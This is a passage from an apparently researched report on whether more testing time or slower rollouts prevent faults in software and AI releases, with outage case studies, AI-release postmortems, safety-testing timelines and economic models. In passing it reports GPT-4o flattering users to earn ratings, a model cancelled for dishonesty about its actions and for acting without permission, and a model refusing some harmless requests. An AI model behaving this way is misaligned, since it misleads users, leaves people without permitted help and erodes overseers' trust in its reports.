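These are still correlations. A team under heavy pressure might adopt more AI and also make more mistakes, or a team with an unreliable product might turn to AI for help fixing it. DORA also relies on what people say about their own teams, and someone who has had a bad month may remember both the AI and the failures more vividly. When the result changes from one year to the next, it may be because the AI models improved, people learned to use them, or different people answered the survey.

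Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, reported in September that DORA had cancelled that year's survey and annual report, so there will be no 2026 edition to compare. DORA did publish a report in May on the financial return from AI. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about it, reports a 242% rise in incidents per pull request (a developer's proposal to add a set of changes to the shared code) and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. If both figures described the same teams, their monthly pull requests would have had to fall by more than half. But the post also reports that teams using AI took on more coding work, so the figures probably come from different groups or averages.

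The same post gives a more modest estimate from DORA's financial model, in which the change fail rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. At those rates, a company that went from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 would see its failed changes rise from 50 to 120, and 50 of the 70 extra failures would come from the greater number of changes alone. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes a similar increase in code changes at the music-streaming company, which responded by reviewing its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to roll changes back.

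### Evidence on AI-written code

The most striking statistics about AI-written code and outages come from companies that sell products to address the problem. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the engineering magazine LeadDev, reports a survey by Undo, which makes debugging tools. Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026, and 81% said their organisation had experienced an outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

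That figure is weak evidence about whether AI code is less reliable than human code. Large companies have incidents all the time, and if AI writes much of their code, many of those incidents will involve it. A useful comparison would be incidents per thousand changes for code written with and without AI. Undo's other answers are more informative about how incidents could happen. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code went live before their engineers fully understood it, and 79% said that their releases came no faster than before AI. For most of these companies, then, faster releases cannot explain the incidents.

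CircleCI, another vendor, runs the automated workflows that build and test other companies' code. Its analysis of more than 28 million workflows, summarised in daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, found that average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but almost all of the gain went to the top 5% of teams. It also found that AI-generated code broke more often and took longer to repair. These records are better evidence than a survey of managers' opinions, but a failed workflow often means that a test caught the fault before it reached customers.

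Independent researchers have mostly studied code quality, not failures in live service. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. Adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain soon faded. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both increases lasted. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than the vendors' surveys. But complex code with more warnings may never cause an outage, so the size of AI's effect on failures in live service remains unknown.

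### Three failures that spread

Averages show little about how far a single bad change can spread. CrowdStrike, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cloudflare published detailed accounts of large failures in 2024 and 2025. CrowdStrike sells security software for business computers, AWS rents out computing power, and Cloudflare protects websites and carries their traffic.

| Failure | What changed | Spread | Repair |
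|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A file of threat-detection rules | About 8.5 million Windows computers in 78 minutes | File withdrawn after 78 minutes; about 99% of machines back after 10 days |
| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | An automatic update to a database service's internet address | One region, including many services that relied on the database | Database back in about 2.5 hours; new virtual servers working normally after 14 |
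| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A database permission, which doubled the size of another file | The whole network, within minutes | Most traffic back in about 3 hours; all systems in under 6 |

CrowdStrike's new rules made its software try to read 21 values when it had supplied only 20, which crashed the computer. A bug in another program, which should have rejected the faulty file, let it through. According to the company's review, CrowdStrike already released new versions of the software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent the rule files to everyone at once without those precautions.

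A staged rollout would have prevented most of this damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the fault would have been obvious without a week of statistics. Withdrawing the file quickly did little for the machines that already had it, because many kept crashing and restarting until someone removed the file by hand. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged deployment for these files.

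Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a bug in how it generated a file for its bot-detection system. Engineers were gradually updating permissions across a group of databases, and the updated databases began returning duplicate entries. The duplicates pushed the file past a limit in the software that read it, and that software crashed. Cloudflare generated a new copy of the file every five minutes and sent each one to its entire network, so updating the permissions gradually did not protect the network.

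Cloudflare updated the database permissions gradually, so for a while some copies of the file came from databases with the new permissions and some from databases without them. The network kept failing and recovering, which led the engineers to suspect an attack at first. Testing each copy of the file on a few machines before sending it everywhere would have contained the fault, and Cloudflare later committed to staged rollouts for configuration changes as well as software.

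The AWS failure began without any new release. Two copies of a program were updating the address of a database service called DynamoDB. One checked that its set of addresses was current, but ran so slowly that the set was out of date by the time it was applied, and it overwrote a newer one. The other copy then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left the service with no address. The defect was already in AWS's software, undetected, and caused the failure only after an unlucky sequence of events, so a staged rollout would probably not have revealed it. AWS runs its regions separately, which confined the direct failure to Northern Virginia.

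### The hurried repairs of November 2026

In November 2026, a run of outages in the United States raised the opposite worry, that organisations were breaking their systems by repairing them too quickly. Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday 12 November. According to *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026), flights stopped nationwide the next day, several large banks had trouble on Monday, and Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures on Tuesday.

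The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how AI could have contributed to the outages. AI tools have made security flaws much easier to find. In November, Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 of them, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Attackers have similar tools, so organisations want to install patches immediately. Yuval Itzchakov, who co-founded a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

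Installing more patches can cause more outages, even if engineers test each one as carefully as before. Suppose each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure. An organisation that installs 60 in a month has about a 6% chance of at least one failure, while one that installs 1,200 has about a 70% chance. Rushed testing would raise these chances further.

It is uncertain how many of the November outages happened this way, and Reuters says that the causes "remain unclear". The most specific support comes from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, who told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that badly installed patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a newspaper report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of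 Congress the same thing. Many of the other experts in these reports had no direct knowledge of the failures, and some sell security products.

US officials also said they had no indication that the outages were related. Hurried patching could still have played a part, because several organisations could have made separate mistakes under the same pressure, without an attack or shared software connecting them. But some of the failures may have been ordinary ones that drew more attention because they happened in the same week. Kitson (2026), in *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs*, notes that the head of the US banking regulator called JPMorgan's outage an "isolated incident".

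The best-documented failure, Microsoft's, does not fit the theory well. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the defect arrived in a July update, which passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But Microsoft had tested mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on machines with more.

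According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), on 12 November planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to others and overloaded them too. At the worst point, more than 80% were unresponsive. Because the defect was months old, Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly undo it, and engineers had to write a new update. Testing on the right machines would have been more likely to help than a slower rollout in July, which would have helped only if it had happened to include a similar surge in traffic.

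The banks could not have safely delayed security repairs, because attackers can exploit a flaw while its owner is still testing the patch. Owners can instead take a system offline, which causes an outage but avoids a possible break-in. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026) reports that some website operators in Europe and elsewhere did this in October 2026 because of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

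Organisations can reduce the conflict by deciding which repairs are urgent. Researchers and companies had disclosed about 100,000 vulnerabilities by the time of the Reuters report, but security specialists knew of attackers using only 1,363 of them that year. An organisation could install the repairs for those flaws at once and test the others for longer. This method may miss flaws that attackers are using unnoticed, and AI may shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and the first attack. Still, treating every repair as equally urgent uses scarce testing time on flaws that nobody may ever exploit.

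### Frequency, size, speed or checks?

How often software is released seems to affect reliability less than the total amount of change or the size of each change. Mozilla began releasing major versions more than eight times as often without a measurable rise in reported bugs, and many of the teams DORA surveyed were both fast and stable. AI tools are increasing the total amount of change at companies such as Spotify. Smaller changes are probably safer, but the evidence for that is mostly correlational.

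Rollout speed mattered greatly at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, where the fault appeared as soon as the file arrived. It would have mattered much less at AWS and Microsoft, where the defects caused failures only under unusual conditions.

Better checks have the broadest support. CrowdStrike's file checker had a bug, Cloudflare did not test a file that its own systems had generated, AWS relied on a check that had gone out of date, and Microsoft tested on the wrong machines. Some of this is hindsight, because after almost any failure engineers can name a test that would have caught it. But the four cases suggest that extra time before a release helps mainly when engineers spend it testing the conditions the software will actually face. More than three months of live use was not enough to catch the fault in Microsoft's update.

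## What do faulty AI releases show about testing time?

Since 2025, AI developers have published detailed accounts of several faulty releases. For each release, we can ask whether more testing time, different tests or a slower rollout would have prevented the harm. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update is the fullest.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI often changes the models in ChatGPT without a big launch. In about a year up to May 2025, it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate the result. The April 2025 update combined changes to how the model used feedback from users, memories of their earlier conversations, and fresher data.

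OpenAI explained the failure twice in one week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which shows little about how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second, longer account described the weakened reward signal and reported that ChatGPT's memory feature had made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

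OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Offline evaluations, which grade a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Expert testers chat with each new model to get a feel for it, and some said this one's behaviour felt slightly off. But they worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

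No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model so clearly at odds with its own goals. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress.

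The company had good numbers, but a few experts were uneasy. It relied on the numbers, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff spent the next two days watching early use and reading feedback, and by Sunday they knew that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began the rollback on Monday. Users had the unaltered update for about three days, and some had a version of it for up to five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, but OpenAI's accounts don't include the number who used the faulty version.

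A longer A/B test would probably not have helped. More users would have made the result more precise, but the test counted thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn them. A model that flatters people to get good ratings will tend to do well on such a test.

A slower rollout is more promising, though the A/B test was also a small release and did not alert OpenAI to the problem. After the full release, staff were reading users' comments, and far more users were writing them. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of users and read their comments for a week, it might well have found the problem while exposing a twentieth as many people. But someone who receives a flattering answer in private may not think to complain, especially if they don't know the model has changed. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

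A test for sycophancy would have been the easiest remedy. For instance, testers could describe a reckless plan to the model and see whether it approved. OpenAI later added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good, to give more weight to expert testers, and to announce small updates. In some cases, it planned an extra trial with volunteers. These volunteers may have the same bias as Microsoft's volunteers for early versions of Word.

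### Three bugs in the systems that run Claude

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults that testing the model could not have found, because the model had not changed. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could read much longer documents. The fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and two days later the share affected peaked at 16%.

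A user whose request went to the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too, so some people were affected much more than the average suggests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were mostly unaffected, as the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

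A second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, relays an earlier company notice that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were affected for 56.5 hours. Sonnet 4 had the problem for about eight days.

The third bug was the hardest to find. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the surrounding software chooses among the most likely ones. Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find these words faster. Under certain conditions, the method returned the wrong list and dropped the most probable word. Engineers had seen a related symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround, which accidentally hid the deeper bug. They removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic rolled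 back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and reaches the right answer. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between models and platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

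The routing bug is a natural test of slow rollouts because for 24 days it affected only 0.8% of requests, much like the first stage of a staged release. Anthropic did not find it in that time. If traffic was steady, the bug misrouted as many requests over those 24 days as it would have by sending every request to the wrong server for 4.6 hours. Over the next six days it affected up to 16% of requests, and could have misrouted up to five times as many. Limiting the fault to a small share of requests reduced the harm but didn't lead to a repair, because nobody was comparing the misrouted requests with the rest.

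Anthropic responded mostly by improving its tests. It developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and began running them continuously on the servers customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters.

### Grok's sixteen hours

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that an update had brought in outdated code that made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said the fault was in software "upstream" of the bot, separate from the language model. The update was active for 16 hours.

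The offensive replies appeared on the day of the upgrade, so the fault was neither rare nor slow to appear. xAI's staff would probably have seen it if they had spent a day privately testing the new version on real threads from X, including hostile ones.

A staged rollout would have reduced the harm from Grok less than it would for a private assistant. Grok replies in public, so one post can reach a very large audience even if the new version writes only 1% of the replies. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports that X deleted some of the posts, but only several hours later.

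xAI's explanation also leaves out some of the background. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that over the preceding holiday weekend the company had instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That was a deliberate choice. xAI presumably did not expect praise for Hitler, but it had accepted a higher risk of offensive replies.

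### Claude Code and the goblins, 2026

This report has already described two of the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool: the bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning and the instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic's account also covers a third change, and testing failed in quite different ways across the three.

The third change was the earliest. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced the amount of thinking Claude did by default, because long pauses sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, this had made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic judged this a good trade and told users about it in the program. Users disagreed, but most of them never changed the setting back themselves, and the company restored the old default on 7 April, 34 days later.

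The reasoning bug appeared on 26 March and lasted 15 days. It got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions resumed after a break, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One experiment hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Anthropic then needed more than a week to find the cause. In a later check, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

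Anthropic tested the instruction about short answers for several weeks before releasing it on 16 April, and its usual evaluations showed no decline. Engineers ran a broader set of evaluations only after the release, and those showed a decline. The weeks of testing were of little use because the tests were too narrow. InfoQ (2026) lists the narrow tests among the reasons the faults got through.

InfoQ also describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 of her session files. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, and several changes overlapped, so her logs cannot separate their effects. Still, she had noticed problems in ordinary work that the company's evaluations did not reproduce at first.

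Anthropic now says it will gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a set time before the rollout continues. It also says more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers get. Waiting would not have helped catch the reasoning bug if staff had kept using a version that hid it.

A sillier fault lasted longer. Over several generations starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models gradually used more metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contrasts this gradual growth with faults that show up as a sudden fall in a test score. OpenAI first connected the habit with a cause after releasing GPT-5.4. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* links it to ChatGPT's optional personalities. The metaphors did no harm, but a more serious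 habit could spread in the same way. If engineers compare each version only with the one before, each small increase may look acceptable.

### Which faults would more time have caught?

| Fault | Live for | Reach | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Up to 5 days | ChatGPT, with 500 million weekly users | A test for sycophancy |
| Claude misrouting | 30 days | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, then up to 16% | Quality checks on live servers |
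| Claude stray characters | 3 to 8 days | Some requests to three models | A check for odd characters |
| Claude dropped words | About 10 to 18 days | Mainly Haiku 3.5, perhaps some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | More sensitive evaluations |
| Grok's extremist posts | 16 hours | Public replies on X | A private trial on hostile threads |
| Claude Code, less thinking | 34 days | Users who kept the default | Offering it as an option |
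| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 15 days | Sessions resumed after an hour | Staff use of the public version |
| Claude Code, short answers | 4 days | Users of three models | A broader set of evaluations |

Grok is the clearest candidate for a fault that more time would have caught, but even that is a guess about what xAI's staff would have done with an extra day. GPT-4o is a partial candidate. With another week, the expert testers might have worked out why the model felt off and written a specific test for it. But OpenAI would have had to treat their unease as a reason to wait, which it did not do at the time.

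The existing tests could not detect most of the other faults, including the goblins. Repeating Anthropic's usual evaluations for another month would not have revealed the effect of the short-answer instruction, and no amount of testing before release would have found a routing error that began on live servers.

Faults that a developer knows about and accepts are a different case, because testing has already found them. Anthropic knew that less thinking would make Claude Code slightly worse, and that Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, would refuse some harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, though its safeguards made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch. Delay helps with such faults only if the developer uses it to improve the safeguard or to consult the people affected.

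### Has competition shortened safety testing?

In April 2025, about two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for testing its most powerful models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the new o3 model had days. The report was based on accounts from eight people, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called it "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

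OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by giving models extra training on dangerous subjects, such as biology, and measuring what they could then do. The Financial Times found that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also often received checkpoints, versions from before the end of training, instead of the model the public would get.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The point about automation is fair, since a computer can run thousands of prompts in the time a person takes to try a few, so less testing time does not always mean fewer tests. But automation helps less when people need to think of a new kind of test, which is where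 the GPT-4o process fell short.

Published testing times give a more mixed picture than "six months to days". The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected them from developers' and evaluators' reports, using an AI model for the research and checking some of the results by hand. These are some of the times for outside evaluators:

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time |
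|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR is an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. The testing times in the table do not decline steadily. METR had more than twice as long to test o3 as it had to test GPT-4.5, which suggests that the "days" in the Financial Times report did not apply to every tester. The six months for GPT-4 is also hard to use as a baseline, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch but did not say how long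 each of them had the model. Many developers publish no testing times.

The testing times are short by the standard regulators have since set. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Only GPT-5 comes close among the models in the table, since METR first received a version four weeks before release. The evaluation group Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

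Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, using existing prompts and benchmarks. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix tests that don't work and repeat them often enough for reliable statistics. But during a longer testing period, the developer may keep changing the model until the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

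Charnock and colleagues also argue that time and access are only partial substitutes. An evaluator who can only send prompts may miss a hidden weakness however long the test lasts. Seeing the probabilities behind each answer lets an evaluator get reliable results from fewer attempts. OpenAI says it has given some outside testers versions of its models with fewer safeguards and let others read the model's reasoning. Such access could make a short test much more useful.

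By mid-2026, governments were sometimes asking for time to test models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July. The kinds of tests were changing too. The system card for GPT-6 Astra covers performance on cases that users had flagged, forecasts from simulated deployment, and outside alignment tests by the UK institute and Apollo.

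The evidence is fairly strong that outside testers often had too little time to do their best work. The evidence that competition was the reason is weaker because it comes mainly from anonymous insiders, but their explanation is plausible, and OpenAI's point about efficiency does not rule it out. None of the faulty releases described above came from a hurried test for dangerous capabilities. GPT-4o's fault was in its ordinary behaviour, which the evaluators of such capabilities were mostly not testing, so giving METR more time would not have prevented it.

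### The failures nobody hears about

All these cases became public because something went wrong in front of users. Outsiders seldom learn why a release worked, or about faults that a developer caught in testing. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a release planned for October 2026 after the model got worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

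This selection makes testing time look less valuable than it is. Suppose a company's updates contain 100 faults in a year. A week of testing catches 80, and the company's tests cannot detect the other 20. The public sees only those 20, and investigators correctly find that a second week of the same tests would not have caught them. If the company concluded that testing time hardly matters and dropped the first week, it would release the other 80 as well. Developers can use the public cases to see where they need better tests, but not to judge how much testing they could safely cut.

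These cases are also a poor basis for comparing companies. OpenAI and Anthropic appear often here partly because they published long explanations of their mistakes, while a company that fixed its faults quietly would seem to have had none.

Some faults go unnoticed even after release. Anthropic's routing bug had been live for more than three weeks when an unrelated change multiplied its effects and complaints jumped. Without that change, the bug might have kept degrading fewer than one request in a hundred, and Anthropic might not have discovered it.

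## What is lost by waiting, and when does faster release make AI safer?

Holding back an AI system protects people from its faults but also keeps them from its benefits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who now wants AI to improve more slowly, acknowledges this drawback. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people could die because of a year's delay.

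Caution has done harm like this before. Grace, who thinks people should seriously consider slowing AI, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many lives a vaccine would have saved, or how soon researchers would have found one that worked.

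Delaying a model does not always delay its benefits by the same amount. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. If AI finds a drug a month later, patients may get it a month later, but if AI finds more drugs than regulators can handle, the drug will wait in a queue anyway and the delay may make no difference. Amodei therefore wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps to discover, alongside stricter rules for AI itself.

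### The safety case for early release

OpenAI has long argued that early release also makes AI safer. In what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a series of gradually stronger systems, watches what people do with each one, and uses what it learns to improve the next. In his February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that is generally smarter than humans, gives people and governments time to understand the technology and adapt to it. He also argued that developers learn best by repeatedly releasing systems and quickly correcting them.

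Some of the faults described above support his argument. Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and only real traffic showed how often GPT-5.4 misused its browser. But developers learn from use only if they look for problems, and Anthropic learned nothing from its routing bug for weeks.

The argument about adaptation is harder to assess because it involves both how often models are released and how fast they improve. A school that sees a slightly better essay-writing tool every two months has more warning than one that sees a much better tool every two years. But if the models also improve twice as fast, the school faces twice as much change a year. Schools that rewrite their exams once a year may not keep up with either schedule.

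If a company withheld its models while continuing to improve them, the public would go on planning around the old ones, and the eventual release would be a bigger shock. People outside the company would also have less chance to notice problems with the models its staff were already using. This is a good argument against delaying release without slowing development, but a weaker one against slowing development itself, which would reduce the gap between the public's models and the company's.

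Early release can also help people defend themselves, for instance by letting them find security flaws in their software before criminals do. Attackers can use the same models, though, so defenders gain most when they get access first. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and OpenAI's early access for businesses both give defenders early access while delaying release to everybody else.

By late 2026, OpenAI was still releasing models in stages and adding new uses after launch, but it was also holding more back and no longer treated public release as the natural next step for every model it trained. It limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, paused training after the break-in at Hugging Face, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman's 2023 post had allowed for this, saying that if the balance of benefits and risks shifted, OpenAI would significantly change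 its plans for continuous deployment.

### A model in which waiting pays

Two economic models show when early use is worth the risk. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, which they call a disaster, some sectors can switch back but others cannot. Their example of a sector that cannot is secondary schools, where ChatGPT may be impossible to remove even if it clearly harms learning.

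A planner who cares about total output, minus the damage, decides when each sector should switch. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is evidence that none is. If *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*) as long as no disaster happens. In the paper's example, *μ* starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

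A sector should switch once

*extra output per year > μλ × chance of getting stuck × total future loss if stuck*

The term *μλ* is the chance per year that the disaster strikes. The loss if stuck includes the output the old technology would have produced, plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output. Both losses continue indefinitely, though the planner discounts the future at 4% a year.

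The other numbers in the example are a 50% chance of getting stuck, growth of 2% a year for the old technology and 2.6% for the new one, and damage between one and five times a sector's output. Take a sector where the damage would be three times output. After 20 years, switching would raise its yearly output by 13%, but the expected loss from getting stuck would equal 44% of yearly output. The gain matches the expected loss after about 35 years, so the sector should switch then. The whole economy takes about 40 years to switch.

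If the new technology grows faster, at 3.8% a year, the same sector should wait longer, about 48 years, even though it is a better technology. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that when the benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, most of their value lies far in the future, so missing the early years loses relatively little of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is instead a reason to switch sooner.

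Companies left to themselves switch to the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A social media company might even profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. The paper suggests taxing the use of the technology, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer track record.

The 40-year figure is an illustration, and it depends heavily on how long a disaster takes to appear. If that took 2 years on average instead of 20, the sector in the example would wait between 10 and 11 years instead of 35. The model also requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, so it can't represent the explosive growth that some people expect from AI.

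More importantly, the planner chooses only where people use the technology, which improves at the same rate however many sectors use it. The model therefore supports limiting deployment by keeping AI out of risky uses for longer, but it gives little guidance on whether developers should train new AI models more slowly.

### A model in which use teaches

The planner in that model learns by waiting, even if nobody uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares this "lab learning" with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology.

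His model has two periods. In the first, society chooses what share *x* of possible uses to allow. Each use brings a benefit *b*, and if AI is harmful, each use also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If AI is harmful, society discovers this by the end of the first period with probability *x*, so the chance of discovery rises from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption. Society then chooses how much to use AI in the second period.

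Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, there is a 40% chance that AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, since 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. But if AI proves safe, which has a 60% chance, society keeps using it and gains 1 in the second period. If it proves harmful, society stops using it. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34, so adoption is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period, because it shows whether AI is safe.

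That calculation assumes that society can stop. The table gives the best share to adopt in the first period under different assumptions. In the columns for lab learning, the laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting the harm if there is any.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Learn by use, can stop | Learn by use, cannot stop | Learn in lab, can stop | Learn in lab, cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
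| 30% | 100% | 59% | 100% | 0% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The shares come from maximising the payoffs in the paper's January 2024 draft directly, because its printed formula for the best share has an algebraic slip.)

If the chance of harm is 40%, the advice to adopt the technology everywhere or nowhere depends only on whether society can stop using it later. If the chance is 35%, the advice depends on where knowledge about the harm comes from. People who disagree about how fast to deploy AI may therefore agree about how dangerous it is, but disagree about whether tests can find the dangers or whether anyone could withdraw the technology later.

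Developers can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall published weights, so the chance to learn from use is a much better argument for hosting a model than for publishing its weights. Even a hosted model may become hard to withdraw once customers depend on it. A company that has dismissed its translators and rebuilt its work around an AI system cannot easily go back, even if the developer can restore the old version in an hour.

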